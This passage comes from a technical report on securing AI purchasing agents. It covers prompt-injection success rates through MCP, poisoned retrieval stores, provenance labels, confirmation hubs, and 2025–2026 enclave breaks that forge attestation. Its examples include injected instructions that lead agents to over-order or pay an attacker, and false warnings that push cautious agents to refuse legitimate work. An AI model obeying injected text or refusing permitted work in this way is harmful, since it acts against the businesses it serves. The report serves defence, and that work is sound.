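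- That request, which MCP calls sampling, does not identify its origin. The server can label its own text as the user's, and none of the three applications that Maloyan and Namiot examined showed users the difference.
- When an agent uses several servers, their outputs all enter one prompt with no record of which server sent what. One server's reply can therefore trigger a call to another.

The paper measures the effect with 847 attack scenarios on five MCP servers, using three models from 2024. It then repeats the comparable attacks with the same tools connected directly, without MCP, and finally tests AttestMCP, its proposed extension to the protocol.

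| Attack | Success with direct connections | Success with MCP | Success with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool responses | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One server's output reaches another server | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Server's text posing as the user's, through sampling | Not possible | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

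Maloyan and Namiot summarise the harm from MCP as a 23 to 41% rise in attack success. Those figures are percentage points, and they match the results for manipulated responses and for attacks that cross servers. Attack success rose less, by 16.6 points, for instructions in retrieved content. Attacks succeeded 78.3% of the time with one malicious server among five, compared with 47.8% when the malicious server was the only one.

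AttestMCP uses no enclave, although Forough and colleagues' survey lists it as backed by one. An authority, possibly an agent software company, signs a certificate listing what a server may do. Each message carries a keyed checksum that shows which server sent it and that nobody altered it. The client marks sampling requests with their origin and asks the user before data pass from one server to another. AttestMCP adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a message, or 2.4 once the client has checked the certificate.

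Maloyan and Namiot tested these measures only as a package, so their results do not show how much of the improvement comes from knowing the source. Knowing the source is most likely to have helped against the sampling attack, which depends on the server's text passing for the user's. That attack's success rate fell from 67.2% to 11.3%, but the certificates may have contributed by barring some servers from sampling.

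Isolation probably accounts for most of the fall in successful attacks between servers. In a separate comparison, those attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time with no restriction, 31.7% when the user had to approve each transfer, and 8.7% when the client banned transfers altogether. AttestMCP's reported result of 8.7% matches the ban, although the paper describes its default as user approval. Which setting was used matters because agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks under the ban, compared with 87.4% with approval and 94.2% with no restriction. The results assume that users read every approval request carefully.

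Knowing the source helps least with retrieved content, where nearly a fifth of attacks still succeeded. Maloyan and Namiot attribute most of the remaining successes to content that a legitimate server had properly retrieved, as happened with the bearings. The signature on the agent's next step doesn't help either, because a tool call formed after reading a malicious reply still receives a valid signature, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes in discussing AttestMCP.

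### What an attested database proves about a passage

Many agents retrieve documents from a store that turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The store does the same with the question and returns the passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction. Forough and colleagues found no deployed confidential-computing framework that protects such a store, and they list this gap as an open problem.

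Suppose the document-hosting firm adds a search of this kind to the contract store's enclave. A valid report and an attested channel would show that the approved program returned the passage. But the documents entered after launch, so the measurement does not cover them. It does not show who wrote the passage or whether the index contains every agreement it should.

*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lets a client check whether a store's operator ran a search correctly. The operator publishes a short cryptographic commitment to each version of the database. If a client disputes an answer, the operator produces a zero-knowledge proof that the returned passages are exactly what the published search procedure gives on that version. This would expose an operator that ranked a favoured supplier first or searched an old copy, without revealing the other documents. A client can check a proof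 in milliseconds. An enclave can give similar assurance for every query, but the client then has to trust the hardware maker, and the protected machine has to run all the time. *V3DB* leaves it to the application to decide which version is current and authorised, and its proof does not show that the returned passages are true.

It therefore matters who could write to the store. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a retrieval system depends on documents that other people wrote for other purposes, and that early releases of several vector databases had no authentication. If the manufacturer's lawyers upload agreements and suppliers upload amendments, a supplier could hide an instruction in an appendix and expect the attested store to return it intact. The store's measured code could require each writer's signature and return the writer's name with every passage.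 The orchestrator could then identify which supplier wrote the appendix, which is useful if it treats suppliers' text differently from the lawyers'.

A signature on a document may not cover how a retrieval system finds it. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) study offline devices that receive signed packs of text and precomputed vectors. The signature shows who published the pack, but not that the vectors match the text. Someone inside the publishing process could leave the text harmless but alter a vector so that a search returns the wrong passage first.

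The device can recompute the vectors, but different hardware gives slightly different numbers, so it has to tolerate small differences. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis calculate what that tolerance gives away. Let m be the angle between the question and the closest wrong passage, minus the angle between the question and the right one. If the check accepts vectors that are up to α degrees off, an attacker can turn the wrong passage's vector towards the question by α, and it wins when

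m < α

For example, if the right passage is at 40 degrees and the closest wrong one is at 43, the margin is three degrees, so a tolerance of four degrees is enough for the attack. The share of questions that an attacker can hijack is therefore the share with a margin below α.

Real margins were small. In tests on five collections of documents, a tolerance no wider than rounding error exposed up to 5.5% of questions, or at most 1.2% after duplicate documents were removed. A tolerance wide enough to accept vectors calculated in a common lower-precision format exposed 98% to 100%. With the wider tolerance, an attack on a small computer running a local model reduced correct answers from 75% to 39%. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis solve the problem by having the verifier compute compressed vectors itself and replace the publisher's. The contract store could solve it more simply by computing all its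 vectors inside the enclave and never accepting any from outside.

### The source-integrity gap

Proofs about data also depend on where the data came from. The supplier's agent could prove to the haulier's booking agent that the load is within the €20,000 limit, but the proof covers only the number the agent put in. If the supplier's database holds €25,000 and the agent commits to €7,200, the proof is still valid even though the haulier's insurance is inadequate.

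To close this gap, Gopalakrishna prefers to put the proving program beside the database and have the database sign the commitment, so that the agent never handles the value. If that is impractical, the database can sign the value and send it to the agent, which then makes the proof. This needs fewer changes but lets the agent see the value.

When the prover runs in an enclave, its evidence contains a hash of the commitment, the rule, the request's nonce and the action, and the proof includes a hash of the evidence. Nobody can then attach old evidence to a new proof, or new evidence to an old proof. A verifier can therefore tell which program read the number, but not whether that program received the true value. An enclave such as Amazon's Nitro reaches the database through its host machine, and the host could supply a false value.

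To prevent this, the enclave has to open its own encrypted connection to the database, and its measured image has to contain the information needed to recognise the database. Any password for the database should go only to an enclave that has passed attestation. The host can then delay the data but not change them. Gopalakrishna has specified this arrangement but has not measured it. It also doesn't check whether the data in the database are right, so if a clerk typed €7,200 for a load worth €25,000, every signature and proof would still be correct.

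### Labels that follow the text

Since no check reliably identifies harmful content, several designs restrict what text from untrusted sources can make an agent do. They label each piece of text with its source, and ordinary code outside the model checks the labels before allowing a sensitive action. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes such systems, including CaMeL, which separates the agent's sequence of steps from the data that flow through them, and FIDES, which labels data by confidentiality and integrity.

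The labels have to survive when a model rewrites the text. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) gives each new text the labels of everything that contributed to it:

labels(output) = labels(input₁) ∪ … ∪ labels(inputₙ)

If the closed model reads the employee's request and a supplier's page, its recommendation carries both labels. The orchestrator's code could then refuse to take the order quantity from any text with a web label.

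This rule is safe but coarse, since one web page in a long prompt gives every later output a web label. A finer rule would have to work out which words affected each output, and *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains why that is hard. A model can summarise a page, or choose a different tool because of something on it, without copying any of its words. A common solution is to separate planning from reading, as KNOX does, and to deny tool access to the model that reads untrusted text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) defines a small programming language for building such agents and proves that untrusted data cannot influence results that its label bars it from influencing. The proof does not rule out influence on whether the program finishes. It also covers only the language, and Garby warns that real systems easily get the tracking wrong at their boundaries.

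Even a perfect label identifies only the source of a text. *AgentSentry* (2026) notes that harmless and injected text can arrive through the same authorised tool and carry the same history. For example, the supplier's real price and the injected sentence about 1,000 bearings are on the same page, so an orchestrator that ignores the page also loses the price.

### Limits on what low-trust text can trigger

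The orchestrator can read the price without letting the page change anything else. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) gives an exact test of whether such a limit works. It compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The agent passes if, for every sequence of actions an attacker can cause, some input could cause the same sequence in the reference agent.

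In Dongol's example, a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the agent follows an instruction to make a second payment to Mallory, that is a violation, because no invoice could make the reference agent pay twice. Following an instruction to change the payee to Mallory is not a violation, because an attacker who can write the invoice could have put Mallory's name in the payee field. The plan uses that field without checking it, so the remedy is to change the plan, for example by checking payees against a list.

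If a plan to order 400 bearings from the cheapest listed supplier is fixed before the agent reads any page, a page can't raise the quantity to 1,000, but a supplier could still win the order with a false price. KNOX's reference monitor enforces a stricter limit of this kind by comparing each call with a plan written in advance.

Defences outside the model appear to withstand attackers better than defences inside it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that attackers who adapted to their target defeated defences inside the model more than 90% of the time. One defence outside the model let through 4.2% of ordinary attacks and 2.6% of adapted ones. That result is preliminary, covers one defence in three runs and has not been peer reviewed.

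Louck and colleagues built a limit for AP2 that ties each cart to the listing the user saw and each payment lookup to the session that requested it. It blocked both attacks that relied on instructions, with no false alarms. The attack that relied on a factual claim created no inconsistency to detect, so the system asks the user to confirm any spending that the original request did not authorise. It does not need to ask if the user states a budget at the start.

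Attackers can also exploit strict limits. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies injected text that makes a cautious agent refuse legitimate work. For example, a competitor could post a false safety warning in a supplier's reviews, and a sufficiently careful purchasing agent would stop buying from that supplier.

### Independent checks before the order

The manufacturer can also require confirmation from systems that never read the supplier's page. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) compares this with medicine, where a doctor's prescription for a controlled drug depends on separate records and licences. The paper's agent plans freely but has no authority to carry out high-risk actions itself.

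1. The agent declares the action it intends, and a central service, the hub, returns a random identifier and a list of the confirmations it needs.
2. The agent asks each independent source for a confirmation. The source signs the fact together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and applies a fixed rule to the facts.
4. If the rule permits the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow, signed permission to do so.

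The hub could query the manufacturer's stock system for the number of bearings needed and the accounts system for the supplier's bank details. The stock system would return 400, and the hub would reject the order for 1,000. The hub can verify only that the stock system signed the number, so it would not catch an error in the stock record. A fact may change between the check and the action, although a short expiry time limits this risk. Salfeld-Nebgen also acknowledges that an agent could request a permitted action for the wrong reason.

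Attestation can make these defences harder to switch off, because label rules and a hub policy built into measured images have the same protection as the spending limit. Attested channels also make labels more reliable by strengthening the check that text labelled "contract store" came from there. In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, the owner's approvals arrive over a hardware-attested channel that the model cannot write to, so injected text cannot forge an approval.

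With these measures in place, the quantity would come from the employee, the bank details from the accounts system and the spending limit from measured code. The choice among approved suppliers would still depend on the content of their pages. The manufacturer could ask an employee to confirm that choice, or have the orchestrator compare each advertised price with the supply agreement and reject any price that differs.

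## What one broken enclave does to the rest

The manufacturer's spending limit, label rules and payee checks run as measured code, so they are only as reliable as the hardware that protects and measures them. Researchers broke that hardware several times in 2025 and 2026, on both Intel and AMD processors, sometimes for less than $1,000. The consequences for a composite agent depend on what the attacker obtains.

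- In a *leak*, the attacker reads one machine's protected memory. They learn the data and keys that the machine held, but evidence from other machines stays reliable.
- With a *stolen attestation key*, the attacker can sign evidence for software that never ran. Verifiers accept it because the signature leads back to Intel or AMD.
- A *product-line flaw* gives every machine of one design the same weakness until its operator installs a fix, if a fix exists.

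One attack can cause more than one of these. A flaw in a product line may let operators steal attestation keys from their own machines, and a leak from one machine can spread to any other that shares a key with it.

### TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM

Three attacks published in 2025 use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its socket. The attacker therefore needs physical access to the server.

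| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 30 September 2025 | 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Researchers | A team that included five of the six TEE.fail researchers | De Meulemeester, Oswald, Verbauwhede and Van Bulck | Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm van Schaik, LLC |
| Intel processors affected | 3rd-generation Xeon | 3rd-generation Xeon | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, and Xeon 6 |
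| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Low | Under $1,000 |
| What the attacker obtained | A key that signs false SGX evidence | Secrets from protected memory | A key that signs false SGX and TDX evidence, and secrets from an AMD virtual machine |

All three exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can learn something when a ciphertext repeats. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, calls this a major root cause of TEE.fail and Battering RAM, and notes that fixing it would require changing the processor.

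Chuang, Seto and colleagues built the equipment for *TEE.fail* from second-hand parts, although earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. Reports differ on how long the attack takes. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, gives three minutes and notes that the attacker must also control the operating system's kernel. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses enclaves, gives about 15 minutes. Either would fit into a maintenance visit, and the server's owner already controls its kernel.

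On Intel, the team extracted the key that certifies a machine's evidence from a server with Intel's best security rating, "UpToDate", which let them sign evidence for any software on any computer. On AMD, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, but not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. Sakurai explains that Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory, where this kind of attack can reach them. The same physical access would therefore expose the orchestrator's secrets on either platform, and on Intel it would also let the attacker sign false evidence about which software is running.

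Chuang and colleagues then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU workloads with no protection, by combining forged evidence for the virtual machine with a genuine GPU report from a different computer. The purchasing agent's model server is open to the same attack because its verifier relies on measured code in the virtual machine to tie the GPU to that machine. If the evidence for that code is false, the GPU's signature shows only that a genuine GPU exists somewhere.

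Secret Network, a blockchain system that keeps its contracts' data private, gives all its validating machines the same master key. The team also obtained this key by reading memory on one machine, which broke the confidentiality of the whole network.

Neither vendor treated the attack as a defect. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) places such physical attacks outside the scope of what its products defend against. AMD took the same position and planned no firmware update, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside a laboratory.

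The vendors' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre's guards. It fits the purchasing agent less well, because the hosting company and the document-hosting firm can each reach the machines they run, and the enclaves were supposed to exclude both.

### Software attacks in 2026

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that lets a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of SEV-SNP virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. The attack worked every time, without physical access or any code running inside the victim's machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The researchers confirmed it on AMD's Zen 5 processors, and AMD also issued fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4.

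Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, found a more lasting problem on Milan, the first EPYC generation to support SEV-SNP. AMD derives each chip's report-signing key from a secret root seed by repeated hashing. In slightly simplified form:

s₂₅₅ = root seed

sᵢ₋₁ = Hash(sᵢ)

Firmware with security version v receives a key derived from s_v. An attacker who breaks version 20 can compute the values for version 19 and below, but cannot reverse the hash to reach version 21, so a firmware update normally restores trust in the chip. Shen and Qin extracted the root seed through software alone, and anyone who has that seed can compute the key for every version. Requiring the latest firmware therefore doesn't protect a verifier, because an attacker with the seed can sign as that version too.

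AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the weakness Shen and Qin used to gain access as a legacy attack that firmware has blocked since 2021. In a reply that Shen and Qin print, AMD says the seed theft needs no action because it depends on that older weakness. This reply is inadequate because customers don't control the firmware. In SEV-SNP's threat model the cloud provider may be the attacker, and it can install old firmware, take the seed and return to the current version, after which the chip would look fully patched.

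The Hacker News (2026) reported that researchers had since demonstrated two more attacks, Mior and Skyfall, on AMD server processors. Both require control of the hypervisor, and Mior also requires control of the BIOS. AMD dated its first fixes 12 August and planned to send server makers the remaining firmware in November and December. On 14 September, The Hacker News reported DDRop, an attack on both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP.

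### One stolen key and the purchasing agent

Suppose an attacker has stolen one attestation key from a make of processor that the agent's verifiers accept. The key need not come from any machine the agent uses. If a verifier accepts every genuine Intel processor, a key from a second-hand server the attacker owns works as well as one from the model server.

**Attested channel.** The attacker signs evidence for the approved model server, bound to a connection that ends on an ordinary computer. To receive the prompts, they must also get the orchestrator to connect to that computer. This is difficult for a stranger if the orchestrator also checks the hosting company's web certificate, but easy for the hosting company, which controls the address and the certificate. The attacker can then read the discounts in the prompts and change the model's answers. They cannot make the orchestrator exceed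 its spending limit, because that check runs elsewhere.

**Credential broker.** An attacker who sends the broker forged evidence for the orchestrator receives a genuine credential in the orchestrator's name. They can use it to request every supply agreement from the contract store, and may also get the key for the closed model's API if the key store accepts the same name. One forged report therefore gives access to every service that accepts the credential, although none of those services receives the report. The damage would be greater if the broker ran in an enclave that leaked its signing key.

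A transparency log does not protect against evidence forged with a key from a broken enclave, because it records which builds exist, not which machines run them. The attacker copies the hash of an approved build from the public log into the forged evidence, and the receipt is valid because the build really is in the log. If many companies share one log and clients accept any build in it, the attacker can use the same key to imitate software from any of them. The key does not let the attacker add or remove log entries.

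**Chain of agents.** The result depends on which agent in the chain is forged. A forged booking agent learns the load's value and can work out the price of €18 per bearing. If the supplier's agent is forged, it receives the order and can also claim to have checked a booking agent that does not exist. The finance director's check of the orchestrator would still succeed, and the orchestrator would truthfully report that the supplier's agent had passed.

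| Arrangement | Checks that still pass | What could reveal the forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Attested channel | Signature, nonce, measurement and binding to the connection | A processor identifier that is not on a list of the hosting company's machines |
| Credential broker | The credential, at every service | A broker record of a credential that no running copy of the orchestrator requested |
| Transparency log | The inclusion proof and the witnesses' signatures | A second log that lists the fleet's hardware, as Apple's does |
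| Chain of agents | Every check of the other agents | The haulier's own booking records or list of machines |

The last column works only if somebody keeps those lists and records and compares them with the evidence. It also fails if the stolen key came from a machine on the list.

### Independent and shared failure

Suppose each of the purchasing agent's six parts has a probability of 0.99 of being sound, and that their failures are independent. The probability that all six are sound is

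0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94

so there is a chance of about 6% that at least one has failed. For the two parts without enclaves, "sound" can only mean that their operators behave as they promise.

Real failures are not independent. The model server and the contract store both run on Intel TDX, so one flaw in TDX could break both. Let s be the probability of a failure that breaks every part at once and q the probability that a given part fails for its own reasons. Then

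P(all six sound) = (1 − s)(1 − q)⁶

The table keeps each part's total risk at about 1% and changes how much of that risk they share.

| Source of the 1% risk | All six parts sound | All six parts broken |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each part | 94.1% | One in a trillion |
| Half shared, half separate | 96.6% | About 0.5% |
| Entirely shared | 99% | 1% |

Using the same kind of hardware throughout therefore lowers the chance that any part is broken, but greatly raises the chance that all of them are broken at once. If the finance director cares only whether any machine leaked the discounts, one good kind of hardware may suit her better than six. If she relies on one part to catch another's failure, for example by comparing the orchestrator's record with the contract store's, shared hardware can make that check unreliable.

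The calculation also leaves out machines that do not belong to the agent. Imagine that a verifier accepts any of a million genuine processors and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of having lost its key. The chance that at least one key is in an attacker's hands is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

These figures are invented, but they show why the number of machines a verifier accepts matters. Restricting the list to the hosting company's 50 servers would reduce the chance to about one in 20,000.

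### When a second vendor helps

Requiring two vendors helps if an attacker has to break both. For example, the manufacturer's bank could accept a payment only with two signatures, one from an AMD enclave and one from an Intel enclave, each of which checks the spending limit separately. If each enclave has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. Splitting a secret key between the two enclaves has the same effect, provided that neither ever holds the whole key.

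It harms confidentiality if both vendors' machines see the same plaintext, because a break in either is enough. The chance of a leak rises from 1% to

1 − 0.99² = 1.99%

On the model server, a prompt passes unprotected through both Intel's processor and NVIDIA's GPU, so a break in either can expose it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that having more operators run the same work makes tampering easier to detect, but each operator that holds a secret is another place it can leak. Multi-party computation avoids this added risk of leaks, but it makes calls slower and increases network traffic. VET's composition theorem implies that an attacker who can forge one component's proof can falsify the whole trace.

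Two vendors may also be less independent than they look. TEE.fail worked against both Intel and AMD because both encrypt memory deterministically. If a fifth of each vendor's 1% risk comes from a shared weakness, the chance that both fail is at least 0.2%, twenty times the 0.01% chance if their failures were independent. The bank would also reject every payment whenever either enclave was out of service.

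### Patch levels and revocation

For a flaw that firmware can fix, the verifier can insist on the fixed version. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives the minimum version that should appear in the attestation report for each processor line affected by Fabricked. For a flaw in microcode loading, AMD lets a confidential virtual machine check its report to see whether the fix is active. A similar check is sometimes possible for physical attacks. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that the company patched even though it was outside its threat model, and a status bit shows whether a machine has the fix.

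Requiring a minimum firmware version doesn't protect a verifier until a fixed version exists. Fabricked was reported to AMD in August 2025. AMD released the main server patches in November and December and published the minimum versions in April 2026, so for the first months a verifier had no safe version to require. A minimum version also can't help against TEE.fail, which no firmware update can fix, or against a stolen Milan root seed, which an attacker can use to sign for any version. The safest response to the Milan theft is to refuse that processor generation, which AMD's certificates identify.

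If a key theft is discovered, the vendor can revoke the key's certificate. Sakurai warns that the owner must first report the theft and may then have to wait for the vendor to act. A theft may also go unreported if the thief uses the key rarely and carefully. An Intel machine can recover through a factory reset, which gives the platform a new identifier, so endorsements of the old identity no longer apply. A Milan chip's root seed is part of the chip and can't be replaced in an equivalent way.

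### Proof of which data centre holds the machine

Because the memory attacks need physical access, a verifier can reduce the risk by accepting only machines in guarded buildings. An ordinary attestation report does not show whether a machine is in one. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how someone could run Google's published firmware in a basement and obtain TDX evidence that looks just like evidence from Google's data centre. Google was reportedly working on a way to tell the two apart. After TEE.fail, every blockchain network that published a response either already limited who could run a machine or began to do so.

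Sakurai compares several ways to prove who is responsible for a machine.

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Hardware covered | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK, a replacement signing key | A cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD SEV-SNP | Apparently not open to other organisations |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel SGX and TDX | Intel only |
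| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Machines with a physical or virtual TPM | Takes 300 to 550 ms, and depends on the TPM |
| Proof of Cloud | Several independent organisations | Any registered processor | Physical inspections and a majority vote |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that the verifier trusts | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA | Depends on that organisation's physical security |

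AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists a timing weakness that could let a local administrator falsify a TPM's attestation keys. If the chip is compromised, the VLEK may be too, since Shen and Qin explain that the chip's own key protects it on its way to the processor.

Sakurai's own proposal, TEE Anchor, avoids the TPM and adds one certificate to ordinary attestation.

1. The hosting company checks a server's evidence on its own premises and reads the processor's unique identifier.
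2. It signs a certificate for that identifier and publishes it with the certificates that lead back to its own root key.
3. When the orchestrator connects, its verifier checks the server's evidence as usual.
4. The verifier checks the hosting company's certificate and confirms that the identifier in it matches the one in the evidence.
5. It can also check a list of certificates that the company has withdrawn.

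A key stolen from the basement server fails in step 4, because Intel's certificate ties the key to that server's identifier and the hosting company never signed for that server. The company can also withdraw a machine on the day it learns of a problem, without waiting for Intel. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5.2 ms on TDX and 5.5 ms on SGX. He tested Arm's version only in an emulator because no production hardware was available.

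On AMD, the prototype can read the identifier from the attestation report. A thief who can forge reports could write a listed machine's identifier there, so the verifier should also confirm that AMD's certificate for the signing key belongs to the same chip.

TEE Anchor depends on an assumption that the 2026 attacks weaken. Sakurai argues that flaws in a processor's trusted firmware either show up in attestation or are still unknown, in which case nothing can help. The Milan seed theft exploits a known flaw that need not show up in attestation, because the thief can sign as any firmware version. If the manufacturer's cloud provider stole the seed of its own server, the provider's certificate would still be valid and the identifier would still match.

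The larger limitation is that the hosting company is vouching for itself. Its certificate protects the manufacturer from strangers with stolen keys, but not from a technician with an interposer and legitimate access to the server room. The manufacturer also has to trust the company to have bought hardware that hasn't been tampered with, since Sakurai leaves supply-chain tampering out of scope. This still requires less trust than relying on everyone who can administer the server remotely. For the supplier's sub-agent, whose host nobody knows in advance, the orchestrator's admission rule could accept certificates from a short list of large cloud providers.

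### Short credential lives and recovery

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a copied credential, but not how long a thief with an attestation key can obtain new ones. Suppose an attacker steals a key on 1 March, the manufacturer discovers the theft on 10 March, and the vendor revokes the key on 14 March. The attacker has access for 13 days, plus up to an hour if credentials last an hour or up to a day if they last a day. Most of that time passes before the manufacturer discovers the theft. Withdrawing the machine's certificate on 10 March, as TEE Anchor allows, would end the attacker's access four days earlier.

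Even the one-hour limit works only if the broker asks for fresh evidence at each renewal and checks it against the revocation lists.

Revoking the key doesn't recover the secrets the attacker collected. The manufacturer would have to replace every secret the false machine could have obtained, including its key for the closed model's API, its payment credentials and any TLS key that left an enclave. It would also have to review the orders placed since 1 March, because the attacker could have changed the model's answers. Separate keys for each machine would shorten this work, because a shared key, like Secret Network's, has to be replaced on every machine at once.

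The manufacturer cannot replace the discounts in this way. A competitor who has read the supply agreements will know the terms until the manufacturer renegotiates them. The manufacturer can reduce that loss only beforehand, by having the orchestrator send each part just the terms it needs for the current order.
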